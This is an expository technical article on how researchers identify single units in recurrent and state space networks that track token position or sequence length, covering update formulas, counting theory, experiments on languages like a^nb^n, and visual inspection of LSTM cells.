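# Identifying single neurons that track position or length in recurrent sequence models

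## Recurrent networks, their units, and what counts as position or length

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time. The items, called tokens, may be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters, depending on the model. The network keeps a fixed-size list of numbers, the state vector, and updates it after each token. Training adjusts the weights that govern the update, and nobody specifies what any particular number in the list should represent. Yet researchers have found that some of the numbers in trained networks rise or fall steadily as the network processes more text, so a person who saw only one of them could estimate how many tokens had passed. Whether such a number can be said to track length depends on how the network computes it and on what "length" means.

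Most studies of this kind date from 2015 to 2019, when recurrent networks were the usual tool for language modelling and machine translation. Transformers, which process all the tokens of a training sequence in parallel, have since replaced them. Interest in recurrent networks has revived, largely because they need less memory when they run. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) found a way to train recurrent networks in parallel too, and built 7-billion-parameter models from adapted versions of the two classic designs, the LSTM and the GRU. These models predicted text about as well as Transformers of similar size.

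### The state vector and its update

Every recurrent network has the general form that Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, write as

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is a vector that represents the token at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous token, and $f$ is the same function at every step. $f$ does not take the step number $t$ as an input, so if the state contains a count of tokens, the network has built it up over successive updates.

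A unit, or neuron, is one coordinate of the state vector. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) defines it this way. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey of the field, uses in effect the same definition but extends it to the outputs of other network components. A unit has one value per token, so studying it over a text of a thousand tokens means studying a list of a thousand values.

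The simplest design in common use is the tanh network. With the constant bias terms left out, as Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, leave them out, its update is

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ hold learned weights, and tanh maps each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. $U$ mixes all the old coordinates into each new one, so the network rewrites its whole state at every token.

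The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second vector, the cell state $c$, and three gates that control it:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1}), \quad f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1}), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1})$$

$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1})$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

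The function $\sigma$ gives values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old cell state the network keeps, from none at 0 to all at 1. The vector $g$ is a proposed change, positive or negative, and the input gate $i$ sets how much of it enters the cell. The output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state $h$, which the network passes to the next layer and the next step.

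A count in an LSTM can be easier to see in the cell state $c$ than in the hidden state $h$. If a coordinate of $c$ climbs from 2 to 4 while its output gate stays fully open, the matching coordinate of $h$ rises only from 0.96 to 0.999. A plot of the cell state would show a clear slope, while a plot of the hidden state would be almost flat. A reported "length neuron" is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which vector it belongs to.

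Cho and colleagues proposed the GRU (gated recurrent unit) as a lighter alternative. It has no separate cell state and only two gates, here in the notation of Karpathy and colleagues:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1}), \quad z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$

$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})), \qquad h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The reset gate $r$ sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate $\tilde{h}$. When $r$ is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current token. The update gate $z$ sets how far the state moves from its old value towards the candidate, so a value near 1 overwrites the old state. The original formula by Cho and colleagues swaps $z$ and $1 - z$, so a value near 1 keeps the old state instead. The two versions can express the same networks, but anyone who compares gate values across papers has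 to check which version each paper uses.

The name LSTM also covers more than one formula. The version that Danieli and colleagues adapted ties the input gate to the forget gate, with $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \odot z_t$, where $z_t$ here is the proposed new content. The cell takes a weighted average of old and new content, much as a GRU does, so it can no longer add new content without losing some of the old. A finding about units in the 2015 LSTM may not carry over to this version.

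Networks usually stack several layers, each taking the hidden state of the layer below as its input. Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs with one to three layers and 64 to 512 cells per layer. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) used four layers of 1,000 cells in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, so their network represents a sentence with 8,000 numbers, counting both $c$ and $h$. A search for a length unit therefore has hundreds or thousands of candidates.

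### Reading one sentence and writing another

A language model is a network that predicts the next token from its current state. To produce text, it picks a token from its prediction, takes that token as its next input, and repeats. An encoder–decoder uses two networks for translation because the source sentence and its translation usually differ in length and word order. The encoder reads the source sentence, and its final state serves as a summary. The decoder is a language model that takes this summary as an extra input or as its starting state and writes the translation token by token.

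The decoder also needs a way to stop. Sutskever and colleagues ended every training sentence with a special end-of-sequence token, EOS, and treated it as another word in the vocabulary. At each step the decoder gives EOS some probability, and the translation ends when the decoder outputs it. The model therefore assigns probabilities to outputs of every possible length without an explicit length setting. In *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders*, a study of headline writing, Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues (2016) set the score of EOS to minus infinity in one of their methods. The decoder then could not stop by itself, so they cut off its output at the desired length.

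Good translations have roughly the right length, so something in the decoder's state must make the end-of-sentence (EOS) token unlikely early in the sentence and likely at its end. This is one reason to expect translation models to contain length information. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) note in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* that earlier work had already reported length-specific neurons in such models.

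Attention, a later addition, is a reason to look for position in the encoder as well. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, used it to replace the single summary. At each step, their decoder takes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors for all the source words, with most of the weight on the words that matter for the next output. Between English and French, the heavily weighted words ran mostly from left to right, with local jumps where adjectives and nouns change places. A decoder that works through the source in order could plausibly use information about each word's position in those vectors, though the alignments alone do not prove that it does.

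### Five quantities that a unit might follow

Suppose a language model receives the opening "Roses fade" and generates a newline, "violets", "last", a full stop, and then EOS. The full sentence has six tokens, not counting EOS. The table gives the values of five quantities just after the network processes each token.

| Token | Consumed length | Generated length | Remaining length | Relative position | Distance since newline |
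|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roses | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.17 | – |
| fade | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.33 | – |
| (newline) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| violets | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| last | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.83 | 2 |
| . | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 3 |

Consumed length is the number of input tokens so far, which for a language model includes its own output, since that is fed back in as input. Generated length counts only the tokens that the model wrote. Remaining length is the number of tokens the model still has to write before EOS; it stays at 4 over the first two rows because the model did not write "fade". Relative position is the token's place as a fraction of the whole sentence. Distance since a reset restarts from zero at some marker, here the newline. The best-known example in the literature is a cell that tracks this distance. Karpathy and colleagues saw its value start high and decay until the next newline.

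At the token "last", the five quantities have different values (5, 3, 1, 0.83 and 2), but over the final four rows each column is an exact linear function of every other. A unit whose activation rises by a fixed amount per token would therefore correlate perfectly with all five over those rows, negatively in the case of remaining length. Adding more sentences of the same shape would not separate them. Distinguishing consumed length from relative position requires sentences of different lengths. Distinguishing it from generated length requires prompts of different lengths, and distinguishing it from distance since the newline requires newlines in different places.

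In an encoder–decoder, the counts also belong to different networks. Consumed length grows in the encoder until the source sentence ends, while generated length starts from zero in the decoder. Consumed length does not always match a word's place in the sentence. Sutskever and colleagues fed source sentences in backwards, which raised their score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, from 25.9 to 30.6. Their encoder would read "Roses" as the sixth token of the example.

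Whether a coordinate looks like an exact counter also depends on the unit of measurement. The networks of Karpathy and colleagues read single characters, whereas Kikuchi and colleagues measured length in bytes. A state coordinate that adds up characters would increase by seven at "violets" and by four at "last". A researcher who plotted it against the number of words would see a noisy counter, even though it counts characters exactly.

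### Reading in one direction and in two

A network that reads from left to right computes its state at step $t$ from only the first $t$ tokens. Suppose two sentences both begin "Roses fade", but one is six tokens long and the other sixty. After "fade", each unit has the same value in both sentences, but the relative position is 0.33 in the first and 0.03 in the second. So no unit in such a network can equal relative position, however long it is trained. The same argument applies to remaining length.

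A unit can still encode an estimate of relative position. If most training sentences have about twenty tokens, then the number of tokens read so far divided by twenty will be close to the relative position for most of them, and wording that tends to come late in a sentence can improve the estimate. On ordinary text, such a unit may appear to track relative position itself, and only unusually short or long sentences will show that it tracks an estimate.

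The bidirectional encoder of Bahdanau and colleagues removes the obstacle. One network reads the sentence forwards, a second reads it backwards, and the vector for each word consists of the two hidden states laid end to end. Suppose that a forward unit holds the count from the start, $a$, and a backward unit the count from the end, $b$, each including the current word. The sentence then has $a + b - 1$ tokens, and the relative position is

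$$\frac{a}{a + b - 1}$$

For "last" in the example, $a = 5$ and $b = 2$, which gives 5/6.

In a single bidirectional layer, tracking relative position takes two units. Each coordinate of the joined vector belongs to one direction, so relative position is available from the vector as a whole but is not the value of any one coordinate. If a second layer takes the joined vectors as input, a single unit there can combine the two counts. Kikuchi and colleagues added the forward and backward states for their attention mechanism instead of joining them, so one coordinate of the sum mixes information from both ends. These differences affect how to interpret results such as Dalvi and colleagues' comparison of a two-layer bidirectional translation model with a one-directional language model, since only in the translation model could a "position neuron" depend on the end of the sentence.

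A decoder generates text in one direction, but unlike a one-directional reader, it starts with a summary of the source sentence, which can help predict the length of the translation. Other designs give the decoder the length directly. In *Controlling the Output Length of Neural Machine Translation* (2019), the model receives at each step an encoding of either the remaining length, $len - pos$, or the relative position, $pos/len$, with $len$ and $pos$ counted in characters. During training, $len$ is the true length of the target sentence. That length is unknown when the model translates new text, so the source length is used instead.

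In one version of their model, Kikuchi and colleagues gave the decoder the desired length only once, before the first word. They set its initial cell state to a learned vector multiplied by that length, reasoning that an LSTM could learn to subtract a fixed amount from a memory cell with each word it writes. In their printed example, with a target of 30 bytes, all the candidate headlines were between 28 and 32 bytes long, while those of an ordinary decoder ranged from 32 to 57. So an LSTM can manage remaining length within its own state. The experiment does not identify a particular unit that holds the count, because this initialization can put a multiple of the length in every coordinate of the cell state.

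### What it would take to say that one unit tracks length

A unit whose value climbs by nearly the same amount with every token will correlate with all the columns of the table on most text. Showing that it tracks length first requires test sentences in which the quantities in those columns do not all rise together. It also requires a comparison with the other units. Sajjad and colleagues distinguish focused neurons, which carry a concept individually, from group neurons, which carry it only in combination, and a unit with a visible slope could be one of fifty that carry length together. Bau and colleagues connect this question to an old debate in cognitive science over whether knowledge sits in single elements of a network or spreads across many.

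A neuron's value can follow length without affecting what the model does next. Visualisation, corpus statistics and trained classifiers, all covered in the survey by Sajjad and colleagues, link a neuron to a concept without testing whether it influences the output. Testing that requires an intervention, such as setting the unit to zero in a running model and measuring what changes. A person who says "this neuron tracks length" may mean only that its value predicts the count, or that the model relies on it to decide when to stop. The second claim is much stronger, and even a high correlation cannot establish it.

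## Theory: which recurrent units are able to count

For a single unit to hold a count, each token must change the unit's value by roughly the same amount without erasing what earlier tokens added. Whether this can continue for hundreds of tokens depends on the unit's update formula. LSTM, GRU and tanh networks differ greatly in this ability, although their formulas look similar.

### How an LSTM cell becomes a counter

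One coordinate of the LSTM's cell state follows $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t$. Suppose the forget gate $f_t$ stays close to 1, so the cell carries its old value forward almost intact. Suppose the input gate $i_t$ also stays close to 1, so the proposed change $g_t$ enters at full strength, and that $g_t$ comes out near the same constant $k$ whatever the token. Then

$$c_t \approx c_{t-1} + k$$

and a cell that starts at zero reaches about $kt$ after $t$ tokens. Because $i_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and $g_t$ between −1 and 1, one token can add or subtract at most 1, but nothing limits the total. The step need not be 1 either. A cell that moves by 0.4 per token, or by −0.4, holds the count just as well.

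In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) describe the LSTM as a machine that can dedicate some coordinates of $c$ to counting in this way. The cell can also skip a token and keep its total, with $i_t = 0$ and $f_t = 1$, or reset to zero, with both gates at 0. A cell that counts characters and resets at each newline would track the distance since the newline, the fifth quantity in the "Roses fade" example.

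These settings are all at the extremes of the gates' range. The sigmoid is 0.993 at an input of 5 and 0.99995 at an input of 10, so the weight doesn't have to be exact, only large enough. Weiss and colleagues argue that this makes the counter relatively easy to reach and maintain during training.

### What a small leak does to the count

A sigmoid never quite reaches 1, so a real forget gate loses a little of the old value at each step. If the gate stays at a constant $f$ and each token adds a constant $u$, the update is $c_t = f c_{t-1} + u$. Starting from zero, the cell holds $u$ after one token, $u + fu$ after two, and $u + fu + f^2u$ after three. Summing the geometric series gives

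$$c_t = u\,(1 + f + f^2 + \dots + f^{t-1}) = u\,\frac{1 - f^t}{1 - f}$$

As $t$ grows, $f^t$ shrinks towards zero and the cell levels off at $u/(1-f)$. The table shows the cell's value for $u = 1$.

| Forget gate $f$ | After 10 tokens | After 50 | After 100 | After 500 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 39.5 | 63.4 | 99.3 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 10.0 | 48.8 | 95.2 | 393.6 | 1,000 |
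| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | none |

The last token of a sequence of length $t$ adds $u f^{t-1}$, so at $f = 0.99$ the hundredth token adds only 37% as much as the first. Over a sentence of twenty tokens, though, the same cell climbs almost linearly to 18.2. Someone who tested it only on sentences could easily mistake it for an exact counter, because a high correlation would not reveal the leak.

In practice the leak can disappear, because in 32-bit arithmetic a sigmoid with an input above about 17 rounds to exactly 1. The number format then limits how high the cell can count. A 32-bit floating-point number can increase in steps of 1 only up to about 16.8 million. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, a cell that adds 1 per token gets stuck at 256, because the next representable number is 258 and 257 rounds back down to 256.

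### Units that cannot leave a fixed range

The GRU's update, $h_t = (1 - z_t) h_{t-1} + z_t \tilde{h}_t$, looks like the LSTM's with $1 - z_t$ as the forget gate and $z_t$ as the input gate. The difference is that one gate does both jobs. Hold $z$ constant and let the candidate $\tilde{h}$ stay at a constant $k$, and the leaky formula applies with $f = 1 - z$ and $u = zk$:

$$h_t = k\,\bigl(1 - (1 - z)^t\bigr)$$

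The ceiling $u/(1-f)$ is now $zk/z = k$. Closing the leak raises the ceiling in the LSTM, but in the GRU it also shrinks the step by the same factor, so the ceiling doesn't change. Because $k$ is the output of a tanh, the ceiling cannot exceed 1. The same limit applies to any LSTM that ties its input gate to its forget gate, including the adapted LSTM of Danieli and colleagues described earlier. Weiss and colleagues note that this tie prevents a single coordinate from counting without limit.

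A tanh unit can imitate a counter if its recurrent weight is 1 and each token adds a small $w$, so that $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1} + w)$. Tanh barely changes small values, so the unit climbs steadily at first. But tanh shrinks larger values more, and with $w = 0.001$ the unit stalls near 0.14, where tanh subtracts as much at each step as the token adds.

A bounded unit can still give every count a different value in exact arithmetic, by packing the values closer and closer together. A GRU unit with $z = 0.01$ and $k = 1$ moves by 0.01 at the first token, by about 0.004 at the hundredth and by 0.0000004 at the thousandth. A few hundred tokens later, the step is too small to change the unit's value in 32-bit arithmetic. Any noise from the words would hide the step long before that.

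Weiss and colleagues turn this into a formal distinction by assuming finite precision, meaning that a number may have any number of digits before the point but only a fixed number after it. A unit confined to the range from −1 to 1 then has a fixed number of possible values, and so does a whole network of such units. The network is therefore a finite-state machine and cannot count without limit, whereas an LSTM's cell state can. *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (2020) covers a related result by Merrill that, in the limit, GRUs and tanh networks can recognise only the regular languages (those a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise), while LSTMs can also recognise some non-regular languages.

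These theorems concern counting without limit, so they do not rule out a GRU that counts to 100. Ten units with a thousand distinguishable values each have $10^{30}$ joint states, far more than anyone needs to count the words of a sentence. It is harder to say whether a network could learn to spread a count over several bounded units. Weiss and colleagues examine one obvious scheme, a binary counter in which each unit's sign stands for one digit. They prove that a single-layer tanh network cannot implement it for three or more digits if one token must raise the count and another lower it. They also expect, but do not prove, that no such scheme would extend to digits the network never used in training.

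Plain recurrent networks have trouble counting because of their squashing function, not because they lack gates. If such a network uses ReLU instead, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, its units' values have no upper limit. Weiss and colleagues give this kind of network two coordinates per counter, one for increments and one for decrements. The count is the difference between the two, so neither coordinate holds it alone.

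### Tests on strings that require counting

Researchers have mostly used artificial languages to find out whether trained networks count. The language $a^nb^n$ consists of strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. To recognise these strings, or to predict where they end, a network must retain the number of a's. The language $a^nb^nc^n$ adds an equal run of c's and requires two counters. The test strings should be longer than any in training, because a network could handle the training lengths by memorising them.

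Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to accept or reject strings. Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini (2018), in *Counting in Language with RNNs*, trained much smaller networks to predict the next symbol, with 20 seeds per design for $a^nb^n$ and 10 for $a^nb^nc^n$. They also tried LSTMs with peepholes, which are extra connections that feed the cell state directly into the gates.

| Study | Network | Language | Largest $n$ in training | Correct up to |
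|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | LSTM | $a^nb^n$ | 100 | 256 |
| Weiss and colleagues | GRU | $a^nb^n$ | 100 | 38 |
| Weiss and colleagues | LSTM | $a^nb^nc^n$ | 50 | 100 |
| Weiss and colleagues | GRU | $a^nb^nc^n$ | 50 | errors by $n = 9$ |
| Fun and colleagues | LSTM, 2 units | $a^nb^n$ | 10 | best seed 32, mean 19 |
| Fun and colleagues | GRU, 2 units | $a^nb^n$ | 10 | best seed 40, mean 5 |
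| Fun and colleagues | GRU, 3 units | $a^nb^n$ | 10 | best seed 30, mean 11 |
| Fun and colleagues | LSTM, 2 layers, size 8 | $a^nb^nc^n$ | 40 | best seed 90, mean 56 |
| Fun and colleagues | GRU, 2 layers, size 8 | $a^nb^nc^n$ | 40 | best seed 52, mean 44 |

Weiss and colleagues' GRU failed within its training range, accepting strings with one extra b as well as correct ones when $n$ exceeded 38. On random test strings that were either correct or off by one or two symbols, the LSTM scored 100% on $a^nb^n$ and 98.6% on $a^nb^nc^n$, while the GRU scored about 87% on both.

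Their activation plots are more informative than the scores. The LSTM misclassified a string of a thousand a's followed by a thousand b's, but its cell state still climbed and descended cleanly. On $a^nb^nc^n$, two coordinates did the counting, as they would in a hand-designed solution. They could find no clear counting coordinate in the GRUs. The LSTM's errors came from gates that did not fully saturate. They give the example of a cell that gains 0.99 per a and loses 0.98 per b. After a hundred of each, it has a surplus of 1, so it would need one extra b to return to roughly zero. The real network made this kind of error on longer strings.

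The results of Fun and colleagues are more mixed than their conclusion that the GRU counts worse. On $a^nb^n$, the best GRU reached $n = 40$ and the best plain LSTM reached $n = 32$, though the GRU did worse on average. The team recorded the highest $n$ that each seed reached at any point in training, which favors every network. The LSTM with peepholes stands out because two of its 20 seeds, trained only up to $n = 10$, were still correct when testing stopped just past $n = 100{,}000$. The team left those two out of the averages, and the mean of the rest was 18.

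Fun and colleagues plotted one of the successful peephole networks next to the best two-unit GRU. In the LSTM, each a moved one coordinate of the cell state down by about 0.4. The first b shifted the other coordinate, which marked the change of phase, and the count then climbed back to its starting point in equal steps. The GRU followed much the same route, but its steps got smaller and smaller, as the formula for a bounded unit predicts. However, the plotted LSTM is an exceptional seed of a special design.

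### Networks that counted without a counter

Bounded units had learned $a^nb^n$ long before. In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) trained 20 networks, each with two hidden units confined to the range from 0 to 1, on strings up to $n = 11$. In the most successful network, which reached $n = 18$, both units oscillated. They had expected a unit whose value rose with the number of a's, and a search for such units would miss this solution.

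The network counts by changing its state's distance from a fixed point, a value that the update would leave unchanged. While the network reads a's, the state jumps back and forth across one fixed point and lands closer to it each time. When the b's begin, the state moves near a second fixed point and jumps back and forth across it, landing farther away each time, until it is far enough out to signal the end of the string. *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), a technical report on the same task, gives the rates for a network that reached $n = 16$. Each a multiplied the distance by about −0.71 and each b by about −1.46, where the minus signs mean that the state changed sides. The product is close to 1, so equal numbers of a's and b's roughly cancel. A second network in the report counted in one direction, like an ordinary counter, but its two rates did not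 match and it failed after $n = 8$.

Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, worked out the conditions for the oscillating solution. The first is that the two rates must be inverses of each other. Bodén and Blair (2001), in *Learning the dynamics of embedded clauses*, checked this on 60 oscillating networks of a different type, in which inputs multiply the state, and found average rates of −0.68 and −1.42. About 80% of their successful networks oscillated and 15% spiralled around a fixed point. About 5% of runs gave a one-directional solution, which generalised poorly.

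A plot of an oscillating unit's value against the number of a's is a narrowing zigzag. The unit's distance from the fixed point encodes the count, so a straight-line fit to its value would find little. This distance also shrinks quickly, which makes high counts hard to tell apart. At a factor of 0.71 per token, 0.4% of the original distance remains after 16 tokens and about 0.000004% after 50. Wiles and Elman extended their network to $n = 85$, but only by adjusting the weights by hand.

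Around 2001, Gers and Schmidhuber reported in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* that the LSTM beat earlier networks on languages like $a^nb^n$ and was, as far as they knew, the first recurrent network to learn $a^nb^nc^n$.

### State space models

Much of the recent theory concerns state space models, recurrent networks with an update simple enough for parallel training. Mamba is a well-known example. In the notation of Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, the update is

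$$h_t = A(x_t) \odot h_{t-1} + B(x_t)$$

The gate $A$ and the increment $B$ depend only on the current input, not on the old state. Set $A = 1$ and $B = 1$ in some coordinate and it counts tokens; with $A$ slightly below 1 it is the leaky counter again. Sarrof and colleagues use this construction to prove that state space models can handle $a^nb^n$, $a^nb^nc^n$ and several other counting languages. (Some models have complex-valued states, which can also rotate.)

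They also prove that a model whose gates are never negative, such as Mamba, cannot tell at arbitrary length whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Such a model can count the ones, but the layers that read the state have difficulty determining whether a large count is even or odd. So a unit may hold an accurate count while the rest of the network can extract only some kinds of information from it.

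Whether state space models can count depends on the numerical precision assumed. In *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) find that models with fixed-width numbers recognize only regular languages, and that counting requires unbounded precision. Sarrof and colleagues prove their counting result for states that grow without bound. The two results are compatible, and the first applies to real hardware, which uses fixed-width numbers. How much this limit matters for sequences of realistic length depends on the width of the numbers.

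### Which vector to search

The tanh between $c$ and $h$ flattens a large count and can also erase it. If a cell adds 1 per token and its output gate stays fully open, the hidden state is $\tanh(3) = 0.995$ after three tokens. After ten it is $\tanh(10)$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The hidden state is then the same after ten tokens as after a thousand, so a scan of $h$ alone would miss a unit that would rank first in a scan of $c$. Weiss and colleagues and Fun and colleagues both plotted $c$ for their LSTMs and $h$ for their GRUs, which have no separate cell state.

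With a smaller step, the tanh saturates later. At 0.01 per token, the cell takes a hundred tokens to reach 1, and until then the hidden state also rises visibly. The output gate can still obscure this rise, because it multiplies the tanh of the cell value and may change from word to word.

In a standard LSTM, the gates at the next step and the layer that predicts the next token read $h$, not $c$. When a count has saturated in $h$, a researcher can still read it from $c$, but the rest of the network cannot. The network can use the count again when it is near zero, where tanh is steep. Weiss and colleagues point out that comparing a counter with zero is therefore easy, while comparing two large counters with each other is unreliable unless the network can read $c$ without the tanh, which peepholes in effect allow. A cell that counts down to zero at the end of a sentence is thus well suited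 to signaling when to stop, while a cell that counts up from zero could hold the length of the text very precisely and still be of little use for that decision.

State space models have a similar problem. Many divide the state vector by its root-mean-square size before using it. If a state holds a count $t$ in one coordinate and a constant 1 in another, the rescaled count is 1.407 at $t = 10$ and 1.414 at $t = 100$.

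### What training finds

These results don't show that a given network contains a counter. Sarrof and colleagues note that their theorems concern what a model can express, not what it learns. When they trained Mamba on strings of up to 50 symbols, it mastered the counting languages at those lengths but did worse on strings of 51 to 100.

Fun and colleagues suspected the GRU's shared gate was the problem, so they gave the unit separate gates for keeping its old state and adding to it, which removes the ceiling on the state. By the argument above, the modified unit can count, but it did no better than the ordinary two-unit GRU. They then suspected the remaining differences from the LSTM, such as the missing output gate, but did not test them one by one.

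The training method matters too. *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters* (2002) describes a hybrid method that let an LSTM handle $n$ of 1,000 and more. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), an evolutionary search produced networks whose counting units have been proven correct. One of these networks, for strings with twice as many b's as a's, adds exactly 2 to a hidden unit at every a.

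The training text also affects whether an LSTM learns to count. In *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs to read a sequence of fixed length and then name its middle token, which a network can do by counting to the middle. A 50-unit LSTM trained on random words could do this for sequences of 10 tokens. The same design trained on English could do it for sequences of 160, even though both were tested on random sequences of rare words. Giving the network trained on random words more units, up to 800, did not help. All of these LSTMs had the capacity to count, and Liu and colleagues could only guess why training on English led the network to use it.

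## Visual inspection: the cell that tracked line length

The oldest way to find a unit that tracks length is visual inspection. A researcher runs a trained network over some text, records each cell's value after every character, and prints one copy of the text per cell, with each character coloured by that cell's value. A cell that counts produces a gradual change of colour along the text, while a cell that switches on inside quotation marks produces a solid block of colour.

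The best-known pictures of this kind come from Karpathy and colleagues, who trained networks to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. The novel is about 3.3 million characters of almost plain English, while the source code is about 6.2 million characters and full of brackets, comments and indentation. Using their best LSTM for each text, they coloured the characters by $\tanh(c)$, from red at −1 to blue at +1.

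### A colour that fades along the line

One cell had a high value at the start of each line that fell slightly with every character until the next newline. Other cells turned on inside quotes, inside comments, or inside the parentheses after an "if". Another cell's value grew as the code became more deeply indented, which makes it a rough counter of nesting depth.

The *War and Peace* file has a newline about every 70 characters. Because the lines are so regular, a cell that estimated the distance to the next newline would produce the same picture as a cell that tracked the distance from the previous one, except perhaps with the colours reversed.

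Because tanh flattens large values, colouring by $\tanh(c)$ also hides cells that count in large steps, even if they count just as well. If a cell counted down from 70 to 0 in steps of 1, nearly the whole line would be the same blue. A visible fade means the cell moves through a narrow range, for instance from 1.5 to −1.5 in steps of about 0.04.

Karpathy and colleagues had some evidence that the network uses its line position. They compared the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the 20 before it. In the workshop version of their paper, the LSTM's advantage on *War and Peace* is largest for the carriage return. When a newline is due after 70 characters, the previous one lies far outside a 20-character window, so the LSTM must be carrying information from further back. They thought the line-length cell seemed well suited to this. That is plausible, but they compared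 whole models and did not test the effect of switching the cell off, so other cells could be doing the same work.

### Forget gates that stay near 1

In the same paper, Karpathy and colleagues also measured how much of the time each gate was saturated, for every cell and not only those with easily interpreted plots. They called a gate right-saturated when its value was above 0.9 and left-saturated when it was below 0.1. Several cells had forget gates that were right-saturated almost all the time, and the researchers concluded that these cells work as "nearly perfect integrators".

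An integrator keeps a running total of its input, so it counts characters only if each character adds about the same amount. The threshold of 0.9 is also very loose for identifying cells that count. A cell whose forget gate stays just above 0.9 would level off well before the end of a 70-character line, while one at 0.999 would count along it in nearly even steps. Both would appear at the same point on the plot. Karpathy and colleagues also did not report whether the line-length cell was one of the integrators.

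Their other gate findings bear on where to look for a counter:

- No output gate stayed open or shut all the time, which is one more reason to look for a count in $c$ before $h$.
- In the first layer, the gates spent much less time at either extreme than in the layers above. Karpathy and colleagues saw this in all their models and could not explain it.
- In the first layer of a GRU, the update gates were rarely below 0.1, so the units kept overwriting themselves. By the formula for a bounded unit, such a unit gets close to its ceiling within a few dozen characters, which makes the first layer a poor place to search for a long count.

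### Holding on for longer than the training window

Karpathy and colleagues trained their networks by tracing each prediction error back through at most 100 characters, so an error at a closing quotation mark could not directly change how the network processed an opening mark further back. Yet one quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. The researchers hypothesised that such cells first develop on short passages and then generalise to long ones.

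This is not evidence that the line-length cell can count to 230. A 70-character line fits inside the training window, so tracking it did not require generalising beyond that window. Counting is also harder than tracking quotes, because a quote cell only has to hold one value and still works if that value drops slightly, while a counter has to add equal steps and every error stays in the total.

In the Linux code, Karpathy and colleagues grouped closing braces by their distance from the matching opening brace and measured how much probability the LSTM and a 20-gram model gave to the correct character. The LSTM's average advantage increased up to a distance of about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. Although this test used braces rather than quotes, it suggests that a single striking example at 230 characters is a poor guide to how well the network usually does at long range.

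### Length units in other networks

Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, looked for similar cells in a word-level LSTM with peephole connections and only 64 units. They coloured an English sentence by the value of cell-state unit 21, from purple for strongly negative to green for strongly positive, and presented the unit as sensitive to input length. Because the network reads from left to right, length here can only mean the number of words read so far.

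They then correlated every unit with input length, in about a dozen languages, and plotted the strongest correlation for each part of the LSTM. Only the cell state had units that correlated strongly with length. The hidden state and the three gates had none, as would be expected if tanh and a changing output gate obscure the count when $h$ is computed from $c$. The cell state was also the worst of the five vectors for predicting a word's part of speech, while the input and forget gates were the best.

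Qian and colleagues also found length-sensitive memory cells in a second kind of model, which reads a whole sentence and then classifies its sentiment. They had expected this because every input has a length. But the sentiment model never has to predict the next word or the end of the sentence, so it is less clear how a count would help, and it may not help at all. A cell that mostly keeps its old value, and whose inputs are positive on average, will drift upwards as the sentence goes on, whatever it stores.

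Shuffling the words of a sentence would help show what unit 21 tracks, because word order should affect a unit that follows the build-up of a phrase but not one that counts words. Qian and colleagues ran this test on a different hidden unit, which responded to words like "a", and found that it still responded after the shuffle. They did not report the same test for unit 21.

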